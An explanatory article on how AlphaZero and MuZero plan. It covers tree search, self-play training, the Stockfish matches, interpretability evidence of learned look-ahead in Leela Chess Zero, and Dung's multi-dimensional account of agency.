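# Planning and agency in AlphaZero and MuZero

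## What an agency profile is and what AlphaZero and MuZero do

AlphaZero and MuZero are computer programs that play board games better than the best human players. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. MuZero plays the same three games and Atari 2600 video games. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) presented AlphaZero in 2017 and MuZero in 2019. Both programs plan by working through possible continuations before choosing a move and favouring the moves that seem to lead to good results.

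An agent is, roughly, something that acts in pursuit of goals. People associate several abilities with agents, including planning, starting to act without being switched on, and changing their surroundings, as animals do. An agency profile describes a system's level on several such dimensions separately instead of giving it one overall score. AlphaZero and MuZero are good test cases because they plan very well within a setting that people chose for them.

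### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The line of programs that led to AlphaZero and MuZero starts with AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, a top professional Go player, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, recalls that experts had thought such a program was at least ten years away. AlphaGo had a lot of human help. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says it first learned plausible moves from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

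AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and used no human games. It began with random play and took only the black and white stones as input. One neural network both proposed moves and predicted the winner, whereas AlphaGo had used a separate network for each. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that, after three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

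AlphaZero then made the method less specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero's training had relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game, and the program estimated the probability of winning on the assumption that there are no draws. Neither approach suits chess, where pawns only move forward and strong players often draw. So Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, stopped using the symmetries and had the program estimate the expected result, including draws. They still supplied the rules of each game and trained a separate copy for each one, so the AlphaZero that plays chess has learned nothing about Go. A year later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported the full evaluation in the journal *Science*, with wins over a leading program in each of chess,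 shogi and Go.

MuZero was not given the rules either. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, had the program learn its own substitute for them, and tested it on the three board games and 57 Atari games. When *Nature* published the work in December 2020, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, showed how the designers had provided less knowledge of how to play over the sequence of programs, from human games, Go knowledge and rules for AlphaGo to none of these for MuZero. For every program in the sequence, the designers still defined what counted as playing well.

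Researchers have since applied the methods outside games. Google DeepMind's overview *AlphaZero and MuZero* reports that new versions of AlphaZero found faster sorting algorithms and that MuZero improved the compression of YouTube videos.

### State, action, reward, policy and value

AlphaZero and MuZero use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that reflects how well it did, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers.

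White has a king on g1, a queen on e2, a rook on e1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on b6, a rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn. Material is equal, but White can force a win by sacrificing the queen. White moves the queen to e8 with check, and Black's only legal reply is to take it with the rook. White's rook then recaptures on e8 with checkmate, because the black king's own pawns block its escape.

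The state is the situation at a given moment, including whatever the rest of the game depends on. In chess, this is slightly more than the arrangement of pieces on the board. Silver and colleagues also give the network the right to castle, the number of times the position has occurred and the number of moves without progress, since a game can be drawn by repetition or after fifty moves without progress. An action is a move, such as queen to e8. In chess an action leads to exactly one next state, whereas in backgammon the next state also depends on the dice.

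The reward is the number the program receives. In chess it is zero until the game ends, and then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Giving up the queen or capturing Black's therefore does not itself change the reward. In Atari games, by contrast, the program can receive points throughout play.

Value looks further ahead. It is the total reward a program can expect from a state onwards, given how it will play. For AlphaZero this comes down to the expected result of the game, which Silver and colleagues write as

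v ≈ E[z | s],

where s is the state, z the final result and E the average over the ways the game might go. If a position leads to a win 60 per cent of the time, a draw 30 per cent and a loss 10 per cent, its value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. MuZero needs a more general formula for games that pay out along the way. It estimates the expected sum u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ and so on, where the u's are successive rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Chess needs no such discount, so γ is 1.

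With correct play, the position above is worth +1 to White. It is still worth +1 just after Black captures the queen, even though a count of the pieces would suggest that White is losing badly. The queen's move to e8 has instrumental value, meaning that it is worth making only because it leads to checkmate.

A policy is a rule that links states to actions, often by giving each available move a probability. A good policy puts nearly all the probability on queen to e8 here. AlphaZero's neural network computes a policy and a value together,

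(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p lists the move probabilities and θ stands for the adjustable numbers that training sets. It is convenient to call the part that produces p the policy network and the part that produces v the value network, although most of the machinery is common to both. The program consults both during its search. The objective, the quantity a system is built or trained to maximise, is the result of the game for AlphaZero, and the result or the score for MuZero.

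### Closed worlds

Chess and the Atari games are closed worlds. A closed world is an environment that has a fixed list of actions, fixed rules, a defined end and a score, and that can be reset to the start.

This is narrower than the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, the Markov decision process. Plaat defines that as a finite set of states and a finite set of actions, together with the probabilities of moving between states, the rewards and the discount. The definition does not require the process to end or include a way to restart it, but games have both. Chess games can run very long, so AlphaZero's designers cut off training games that exceeded a maximum length and scored them as draws. Resetting made the training possible, because AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess against itself without a loss in one game affecting the start of the next.

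Whether a world is closed depends on the environment, not on how much information the program has about it. MuZero starts without the rules of chess, but the rules are just as fixed for MuZero as for AlphaZero, and the game ends under the same conditions. A baker's world is not closed, because nobody can list in advance everything the baker might do, the regulations and customers change, and bankruptcy does not return the business to its starting state.

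### Why several dimensions and not one scale

Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) treats a system's agency profile as a point in a space with five dimensions. One system may be higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. Taken literally, "A has more agency than B" is then true only if A is at least equal to B on every dimension and higher on at least one. For many pairs of systems, neither has more agency than the other, which would explain why it is hard to say whether a bee or a chess program has more.

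Dung gives two further reasons for using a profile. First, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have used "agency" for different purposes, and their theories tend to fit one dimension each, so a theory built on any single dimension would not serve all of those purposes. Second, a yes-or-no account is not very informative. If only humans are agents, or if nearly every animal and AI system is one, we cannot use the word to distinguish a bacterium from a cat.

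Other researchers have also used agency profiles, but with different lists of properties. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning, and assign low profiles to a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, thinks profiles leave out the type of agency, such as whether it is moral or legal.

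Chai and Railton list learning as a separate capacity, while Dung treats it as part of autonomy and has no counterpart to generality. He defends his five dimensions as useful and leaves open whether they also capture what agency really is. That seems reasonable, but it means that how much a low level on a dimension matters depends on how strong the case is for including that dimension.

### Dung's five dimensions

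Goal-directedness has a minimal form and a more demanding one. A system is minimally goal-directed if it tends to reach certain states in many different situations and to maintain them when something disturbs them. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung asks only whether attributing the goal helps to predict, understand or control the system's behaviour. Bacteria are minimally goal-directed because they reliably avoid harmful substances. A chess engine is too, since it can help to think of it as trying to capture the opponent's queen. A pocket calculator is not, because attributing to it the goal of getting sums right adds nothing to an account of what it does.

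The high level requires goal-directed control, in which a system represents the outcomes of its actions, separately represents the value of those outcomes, and combines the two to choose an action. Under habitual control, the system has learned values for the actions themselves and does not represent their outcomes. In the chess position above, a program under habitual control might move the queen to e8 because similar moves have worked well in similar positions. Under goal-directed control, it would work out the capture, the recapture and the mate, and choose on that basis.

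Autonomy is the extent to which a system functions without deliberate intervention. A minimally autonomous system can start acting on its own, which animals can do but a television or a chatbot waiting for a prompt cannot. A highly autonomous system, such as a cat in Dung's example, also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, enough to show behaviour and develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. A system that learns a great deal but waits for someone to start it would therefore not be highly autonomous.

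Efficacy concerns whether a system's goal-directed behaviour affects the world without help. Dung grades it by the human's role. If a person has to read the output and then act on it, the system lacks even minimal efficacy. Dung places language models that produce only text in this category. Efficacy is low if the system controls a physical or virtual environment under human supervision, or if it is a video-game program whose effects stay inside the game. It is high if the system acts successfully on the physical world with no human assistance or monitoring. By this standard, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but have high levels on every other dimension.

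Dung holds that planning requires, at minimum, a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. It must be learned because he thinks hard-wired behaviour lacks the flexibility that makes planning a part of agency. Reinforcement learning systems generally meet this requirement, since their training rewards the total payoff over time and not just the next one. Beyond that minimum, a system scores higher the further ahead it can plan. Dung does not say how to compare planning forty moves of chess with planning a week of errands, and the difference between them may matter a good deal.

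Intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, is the most demanding of the five, and Dung does not divide it neatly into a minimal and a high level. He proposes two conditions that are together sufficient. The first is that the system has beliefs, roughly pieces of information that it can combine with one another and with different motives, and can revise given new evidence. The second is that it can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a less sophisticated system could act for reasons in some other way. He also assumes that none of this requires conscious experience, and admits that this assumption is controversial.

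Dung concludes that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all. He imagines a robot that picks its movements at random. It technically gets itself moving and affects its surroundings, but nothing it does has any systematic purpose. The other four dimensions presuppose minimal goal-directedness but are otherwise conceptually independent, so a system could be high on any combination of them and low on the rest. In real systems, some of these abilities may still always occur together, and Dung expects advanced planning to accompany general intelligence.

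If a system can be very high on planning while staying low on other dimensions, there are several possible conclusions about agency. Planning may be a technique that agents use but that doesn't make a system an agent by itself. A strong planner may already be an agent with an uneven profile. Or planning in a closed world may be different from, and easier than, what people usually mean by planning. The answer affects how we assess AI risk as well as how we use the word "agent". Dung suggests that an AI system would probably need long-term planning to take power from humanity, and he counts autonomy and efficacy as important contributors to that danger, so it matters whether planning can increase without them.

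## How AlphaZero searches ahead

AlphaZero plans by running a search before every move. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to the resulting position.

Older chess programs also searched trees, but they used minimax, which looks as far ahead as it can, tries every move, and assumes that each side will choose what is best for it. Plaat recalls that generations of researchers had grown up with this method since the 1950s. Trying every move seemed necessary because a harmless-looking move can hide an attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, deliberately skipped moves, yet it worked much better than minimax in Go. Early versions judged a position by playing random moves from it until the game ended and seeing who won. AlphaZero uses its value network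 instead, so the name "Monte Carlo", which refers to random sampling, mostly reflects the search's origins.

### One simulation

A search consists of many simulations. During training AlphaZero ran 800 of them for each move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

A simulation begins with selection, in which the program starts at the root and follows branches already in the tree, choosing a move for each side in turn, until it reaches a move that no earlier simulation has tried. In the next stage, expansion, the program uses the rules of the game to work out the position after that move and adds it to the tree. The neural network then estimates the new position's value and assigns a probability to each move available there. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. In the last stage, backup, the program carries the value back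 along the path to the root. For each move on the path, it adds one to the number of visits and recalculates the average value from the viewpoint of the player making that move.

When the time or the number of simulations runs out, AlphaZero plays the move at the root with the most visits.

The queen sacrifice on e8 from the previous section illustrates this. The first simulation to try the sacrifice adds the position after the check. The second adds the position after Black's forced capture of the queen. White is now a queen down, and a poorly trained network might return a value close to a loss, which would make the sacrifice look worse than White's other moves. If a later simulation returns to this line and tries the rook's recapture, it reaches checkmate, and the search passes the value of a win back up the tree. Whether the search reaches the checkmate depends on how it selects moves.

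### The selection rule

At each position in the tree, AlphaZero gives every move a score and follows the move with the highest:

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value from the simulations that have gone through the move, and N is the number of those simulations. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. The total visits are the sum of N over all moves from this position. The constant c sets the weight of the second part of the formula relative to Q.

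Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus, which is larger for moves that have a high P from the policy network and few visits. Each visit to a move increases its N and shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves increase the total and so slowly raise that bonus. A move with a small P may therefore go a long time without a visit.

Schrittwieser and colleagues give the full rule, with the constants that AlphaZero and MuZero share for board games. There, c increases with the number of visits. It equals 1.25 plus the logarithm of (total visits + 19,653)/19,652, which makes it 1.25 after ten visits, 1.29 after 800 and about 5.2 after a million. Very long searches therefore give more weight to moves with few visits. The rule also puts values on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, which keeps them comparable in size with the probabilities.

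Suppose that ten simulations have gone through three moves, A, B and C, and that c is 1.25.

| Move | N | Q | P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| B | 3 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| C | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A's bonus, for instance, is 1.25 × 0.6 × √10 / 7. B has the highest score, so the next simulation follows B. Suppose this simulation reaches a strong reply for the opponent, and the network values the new position at only 0.30. B's average falls to (3 × 0.58 + 0.30)/4 = 0.51, and its bonus also falls because it now has four visits. A's bonus rises slightly because the total number of visits is now eleven. The scores become about 0.86 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.61 for C, so the next simulation follows A.

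If the search had stopped after the first ten simulations, AlphaZero would have played A, even though B had the higher average at that point. A single result can change an average over three visits a lot, as the eleventh simulation showed. A move collects many visits only if its score stays high as more results come in, so the visit count is a steadier guide.

### Why averaging works against a good opponent

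Averaging seems like a mistake in chess because the opponent will try to pick the best reply. For example, Black might have two replies to a move, one leaving White with a value of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. Minimax gives the move a value of 0.2, since Black will choose the second reply, whereas a plain average gives it 0.5.

The selection rule largely removes the problem, because it chooses Black's moves by how good they are for Black. If 95 of 100 simulations go through Black's better reply, White's average is 0.23, and it approaches 0.2 as the search continues. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that with unlimited simulations this kind of search converges on the minimax value.

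Silver and colleagues think averaging may even be an advantage when the evaluations come from a neural network, which can badly misjudge an occasional position. Minimax selects extreme values, so it tends to pass the largest errors up to the root, whereas averaging partly cancels errors in different directions. This was their explanation for why Monte Carlo tree search worked in chess, where earlier versions had been much weaker than minimax programs.

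### The matches against Stockfish

In December 2017 Silver and colleagues reported 100 games between AlphaZero and Stockfish, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It played white in 25 of its wins. It also beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and beat AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. Every program had one minute per move. Stockfish ran 64 threads with one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already examined, while AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

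Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, did not think the match result meant much and called the match "a comparison of apples to orangutans". *AlphaZero Chess*, by Doggers, quotes his objections in full. He argued that the fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from spending longer on the critical moments it identifies, as it normally does. He also said the version used was a year old, ran more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for that many. Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions, though he also thought AlphaZero could have played better if more work had gone into it.

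AlphaZero used a single machine in its match against Stockfish, which had far more computing power than a laptop. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura therefore described the match unfairly when he complained to Doggers that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like his laptop. His complaint is closer to the truth about AlphaZero's training, which used 5,000 TPUs to generate games.

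A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a larger match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science*. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the same champion version of Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship, and according to ChessBase, a chess news site, it had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions.

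Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent of games. With a draw counted as half a point, AlphaZero's score fell from 64 per cent to about 57. The earlier conditions had probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead, but they didn't account for all of it.

AlphaZero also won matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and against a variant with a strong opening book (a stored library of good opening moves). According to Chess.com's report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black. Some of those losses may have occurred because AlphaZero chose its opening moves partly at random. Its designers set it up this way so that the two programs wouldn't repeat the same game, and they say this led to more losses.

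### Fewer positions and more thinking time

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions. In the 2017 match, it searched about 80 thousand positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The 2018 figures were 60 thousand and 60 million. Stockfish was faster because it evaluated positions with a formula that people had designed and tuned, which takes much less computation than AlphaZero's large neural network.

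Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero makes up for this by concentrating on the most promising lines. When they increased both programs' thinking time from 40 milliseconds per move, AlphaZero's playing strength rose more than Stockfish's. In the 2018 tests, AlphaZero beat Stockfish even with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, searching roughly one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. In shogi, it won 46 per cent of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

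The number of positions a program examines is therefore a poor measure of how well it plans. These tests can't show how much the search itself contributes. The network guides which lines the search explores and evaluates the resulting positions, so a better network would also produce better play from fewer positions.

### The leading designs in 2026

Stockfish is again the top chess program, with a design that borrows from AlphaZero. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it won the Top Chess Engine Championship final of early 2026 by 59 points to 41, its twelfth title in a row. Reckless is a newer program of the same general type. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, an efficient form of minimax that skips a branch once it has proved that the branch can't affect the choice of move. But a small, fast neural network now evaluates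 the positions.

Much of what Stockfish's network has learned comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Stockfish's developers trained version 14's network on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated and billions more that Stockfish had evaluated. For version 19, released in 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

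Leela lost the final to Stockfish in eleven seasons, including 2025, when Stockfish scored 57.5 points out of 100. It missed the 2026 final, which Chessdom called dramatic and unexpected. Hardware complicates any comparison between the two designs, as it did in 2017. In the computer chess forum discussion *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, Uski estimates that Leela needs about €20,000 of graphics cards to match Stockfish on a €500 processor.

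In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues questioned the common belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess. Results since then suggest that neither alpha-beta nor AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search is essential to playing at this level, but the leading programs of both types now rely on learned evaluation.

### What "deep" means

AlphaZero's search tree is much deeper in some places than in others, so no single number can describe how many moves ahead it looks, although people often describe chess programs that way.

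AlphaZero has to search selectively to look far ahead. At 80 thousand positions per second, it examines about 4.8 million positions in a minute. If every position offered 30 legal moves and the program tried them all, it would get through four half-moves (two moves by each player) and only part of the fifth. If it tried just two moves at each position, the same 4.8 million would take it 21 half-moves ahead. In practice, the number of moves it tries varies by position. Where the policy network gives one move a much higher probability than the others and the value estimates support that choice, nearly all the simulations follow that move and the search goes deeper. A move that looks bad may be visited only once.

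Silver and colleagues illustrate AlphaZero's search with an example from a game against Stockfish, showing the ten most visited positions after 100 simulations and then at intervals up to a million. During the search AlphaZero considers advancing a pawn to c6, but it plays a pawn to d5 instead. More simulations can extend a line of play or shift the search to a different one.

AlphaZero usually stops searching a line long before the game would end, and uses the value network's estimate of the last position instead of playing out the rest. An estimate of 0.7 reflects how similar positions turned out in training, and doesn't mean the program has found a way to win. The search relies entirely on these estimates to judge how a line will turn out, except where the line reaches an actual win, loss or draw.

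This makes it hard to tell from the play alone how far ahead a program has searched. The grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave told Doggers that in most of the games AlphaZero won in 2017, Stockfish had detected no problem for about 20 moves, after which its position fell apart quickly. AlphaZero may have searched 20 moves further in some positions, but it may also have rated a position highly because its network had learned that similar positions tend to lead to wins, without having found the moves that would win this one.

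### How far people plan

When Silver and colleagues announced the 2018 results, they said that a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a conventional chess program tens of millions. Hassabis told VentureBeat his guess for grandmasters was lower, about 100 positions. The figures for the programs are for roughly a second of searching, and in a match AlphaZero would examine millions of positions.

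The human figures are rough because researchers can't observe planning directly and have to infer it from people's moves. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues describe the method in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review published in February 2026. Researchers write a program that searches a tree, then adjust its settings until its moves match a particular person's as closely as possible. One such model plays 4-in-a-row, a relative of noughts and crosses on a board of four by nine squares. It scores positions by features such as partly completed rows, keeps extending the line of play that looks best and drops branches with low scores. It also overlooks some features at random, which lets it make human-like mistakes. Models fitted to experts search deeper and overlook fewer features than models fitted to novices.

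Chess has been harder to model, and Kuperwajs and colleagues say there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in it. The older evidence conflicts. In 1946 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference between stronger and weaker players. In later experiments, time pressure or having to count backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts depend more on searching ahead. Other studies attribute experts' advantage to recognising patterns.

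One recent study measured when people plan rather than how far ahead. It used 12.5 million Lichess games, with Stockfish estimating how much a player would gain in each position from a deep search compared with a shallow one. Players thought for longer when the gain was larger, and stronger players did so to a greater degree. People seem to ration their planning across a game. AlphaZero divides its simulations among candidate moves, but in the 2017 match it had one minute for each move, regardless of how difficult the position was.

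Brain recordings give a rough idea of human speed. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that the slower kind of mental simulation, which is probably closer to what we experience as planning, takes about 800 milliseconds per step. That would allow 75 steps in a minute, which is close to Hassabis's guess, although the recordings come from much simpler tasks than chess. AlphaZero examines some 60,000 times as many positions in the same time. Its advantage in search depth must be far smaller, since a person can follow a forced sequence a long way in 75 steps.

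People also appear to cut their searches short in much the same way as AlphaZero. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a theory called "plan until habit", in which a person works through consequences up to some depth and then relies on values remembered from past experience for anything further ahead. The theory explains why people plan less deeply under time pressure and why their behaviour becomes more habitual with practice.

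### What the search adds to planning

The trained network would meet Dung's minimum for planning even without search, since it could have learned to favour moves like the queen sacrifice. Search lets AlphaZero work out a move's instrumental value in the current position. It can find that this sacrifice leads to mate, or that moving one pawn would make it fail, even if the position is new to the network and the network's first evaluation is wrong.

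AlphaZero's level above that minimum depends on how far ahead it plans, and that distance depends on whether we count its estimates or only its search tree. It estimates the result at the end of the game, but it works out particular moves only as far as the edge of the tree. Counting only the tree seems too strict, because human planners also rely on general impressions after a few steps, and we still say that they plan. AlphaZero's level is very high for chess by either measure. The tests with reduced thinking time are better evidence for this than any count of moves, because they show how well the program plays with little searching.

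AlphaZero runs a search for each move and doesn't have to follow the continuation it preferred a turn earlier. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of its games, nevertheless saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose". The consistency probably comes from applying the same network to one position after another. AlphaZero doesn't need to remember a plan in chess, because the board and a short record of the game contain everything it needs to work out its next move from scratch, whereas someone halfway through a week of errands has to remember what the earlier ones were for.

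## What self-play training teaches the network

The neural network that guides AlphaZero's search starts with random parameters, so its guidance is useless at first. It improves by learning from games the program plays against itself. The only outside information in training is the rules of the game, including how the winner is decided.

### The training loop

In each position of a training game, AlphaZero runs a search with its current network and uses it to choose a move, for both White and Black. When the game is over, the rules give the result z, from +1 for a win to −1 for a loss. The program then has a record of each position, the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and the result for the player whose turn it was. Other processors use samples of these records to adjust the network, and the adjusted network plays the next games.

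In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network had to win 55 per cent of its test games against the best earlier one before it could generate training games. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero, which updates a single network continually. They still added random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search would sometimes examine moves it would otherwise ignore.

Training ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each in chess, shogi and Go, or about 2.9 billion positions per game. In chess, that was roughly 65 positions for each of the 44 million self-play matches. 5,000 TPUs played the matches while 64 newer TPUs trained the network. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's in chess after four hours, Elmo's in shogi in under two hours, and the rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol in Go after eight hours. Four hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more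 than two years on a single chip.

AlphaZero rediscovered much of what human players already knew. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered each of the twelve most common human chess openings and played each one frequently at some point in training.

### The loss

Each training step adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

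l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the result of the game and the value the network predicted. One game is weak evidence about a position, since White may reach a winning position and then blunder, in which case the target for the winning position is −1. Over many games such accidents average out, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average result. For the earlier example of a position with 60 per cent wins, 30 per cent draws and 10 per cent losses, the expected error is

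0.6(1 − v)² + 0.3v² + 0.1(1 + v)²,

which is smallest at the position's true value, v = 0.5.

These averages come from games the program plays against itself, so the network learns how a position tends to turn out when both sides play like AlphaZero. The outcome may differ against a perfect player or a very strange one.

The term −π·log p compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's share of visits for each move, π. To calculate it, we multiply each move's share by the logarithm of its probability, add up the products and reverse the sign. In the position where White can sacrifice the queen on e8, suppose the search gave the sacrifice 80 per cent of its visits and two other moves 15 and 5 per cent, while the network had given the three moves probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent. With natural logarithms, the term is 1.98. If the network's probabilities matched the search's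 shares, the term would be 0.61, its minimum for these shares. Nearly all of the 1.98 comes from the low probability on the sacrifice, so training mostly raises that probability.

The term c‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters multiplied by a small constant c, which is unrelated to the c in the selection rule. It penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to fit chance details of particular games.

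The loss has no term for capturing pieces or keeping the king safe. If the network learns to favour either, it is because doing so helped it predict game results or match the search's move probabilities.

### Why search and network improve each other

The network makes its first guess about a position without trying out any moves. The search starts from that guess and examines several hundred continuations, so its visit counts usually favor better moves. Training the network to imitate the search improves its first guess, which gives the next search a better starting point.

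In the queen sacrifice, an early network might give the move to e8 a small probability, so the search needs many simulations to find the mate and shift its visits to the sacrifice. Once the network has learned to give such sacrifices a high probability, the search finds the mate almost at once and can use its remaining simulations elsewhere. The value network also learns that a king shut in behind its own pawns is in danger, so a search that stops one move before the sacrifice can already rate the position as good for White. What the program learns about the ends of games gradually improves its judgement of earlier positions.

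Self-play also supplies an opponent of suitable strength at every stage. A beginner who played only against Stockfish would lose every game and learn little about which moves were better.

However, this improvement isn't guaranteed in every kind of position. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never visit it, and training the network to imitate the search then keeps that probability low. The noise makes this less likely, but it helps less with a mistake that both sides share, because if neither copy can exploit a weakness, it doesn't lose games and the results don't reveal it.

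### Look-ahead inside the network

Turning off the search is one way to find out how much of the planning ends up in the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. The network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when its moves were played directly from its output, without search.

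A network could play this well purely by recognising patterns, for example by learning that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good. Jenner and colleagues investigated whether Leela's network also represents moves that come later. The network has 15 layers, each of which updates a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information from one square to another, so researchers can check which squares matter and when.

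They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have one winning move. To find positions that probably required looking ahead, they removed every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and then every puzzle that Leela failed. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook checkmates on h4.

For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both positions and copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, those numbers must have held information it needed. Copying over the square where White's next move would land (h4 in the example) had a large effect, in layer 10 typically equivalent to cutting the right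 move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most important of the other squares had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50 to about 37 per cent.

One attention head in layer 12 of Leela's network often carried information from the landing square of a later move back to the landing square of the move about to be played. Jenner and colleagues set this connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this hurt the network at least as much as a fall in the correct move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a simple classifier to predict White's next move from the network's internal activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time in positions where Leela finds a single best line.

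The classifier's success alone would be weak evidence, since a network can contain information that it never uses. Together with the other two experiments, it is good evidence that Leela's network sometimes chooses a move partly because of what it will be able to play afterwards. It is less clear how often this happens. The researchers selected puzzles where it was most likely, and most of those puzzles begin with a piece moving to a square where the opponent captures it. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The researchers also found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious.

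Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for moves further ahead in the same network. Counting each player's turn as one move, he found traces of the fifth and seventh moves of the solution, which are the player's third and fourth. The traces were weaker for later moves. A classifier could predict the seventh move better from this network than from an untrained one, but not well, and Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

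Cruz also found that which heads matter most depends on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. When all three moves land on the same square, as they do in the queen sacrifice on e8, two heads in layer 11 matter more. This looks more like a set of related tricks than one general method of search. But in 609 puzzles chosen for having an alternative solution, he found evidence that the network considered both lines. Disturbing the squares that one line depended on often made the network switch to the other.

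The network therefore learns to do some planning itself, though this planning is shallower and less flexible than the search that trained it. The network has the same 15 layers for every position, whereas a search tree can keep growing as long as there is time. These experiments also complicate the distinction between habitual and goal-directed control. In some positions a network of this type appears to represent consequences, which makes it harder to treat the network as AlphaZero's store of habits and the search as the only part that works out consequences.

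### When the network drops the right answer

Representing a winning line doesn't ensure that the network plays it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final output favored a different one. They call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles selected by much the same method. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

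The look-ahead seems to work in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects. The network goes wrong by avoiding the risky move. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 per cent of cases, its value estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move it picked.

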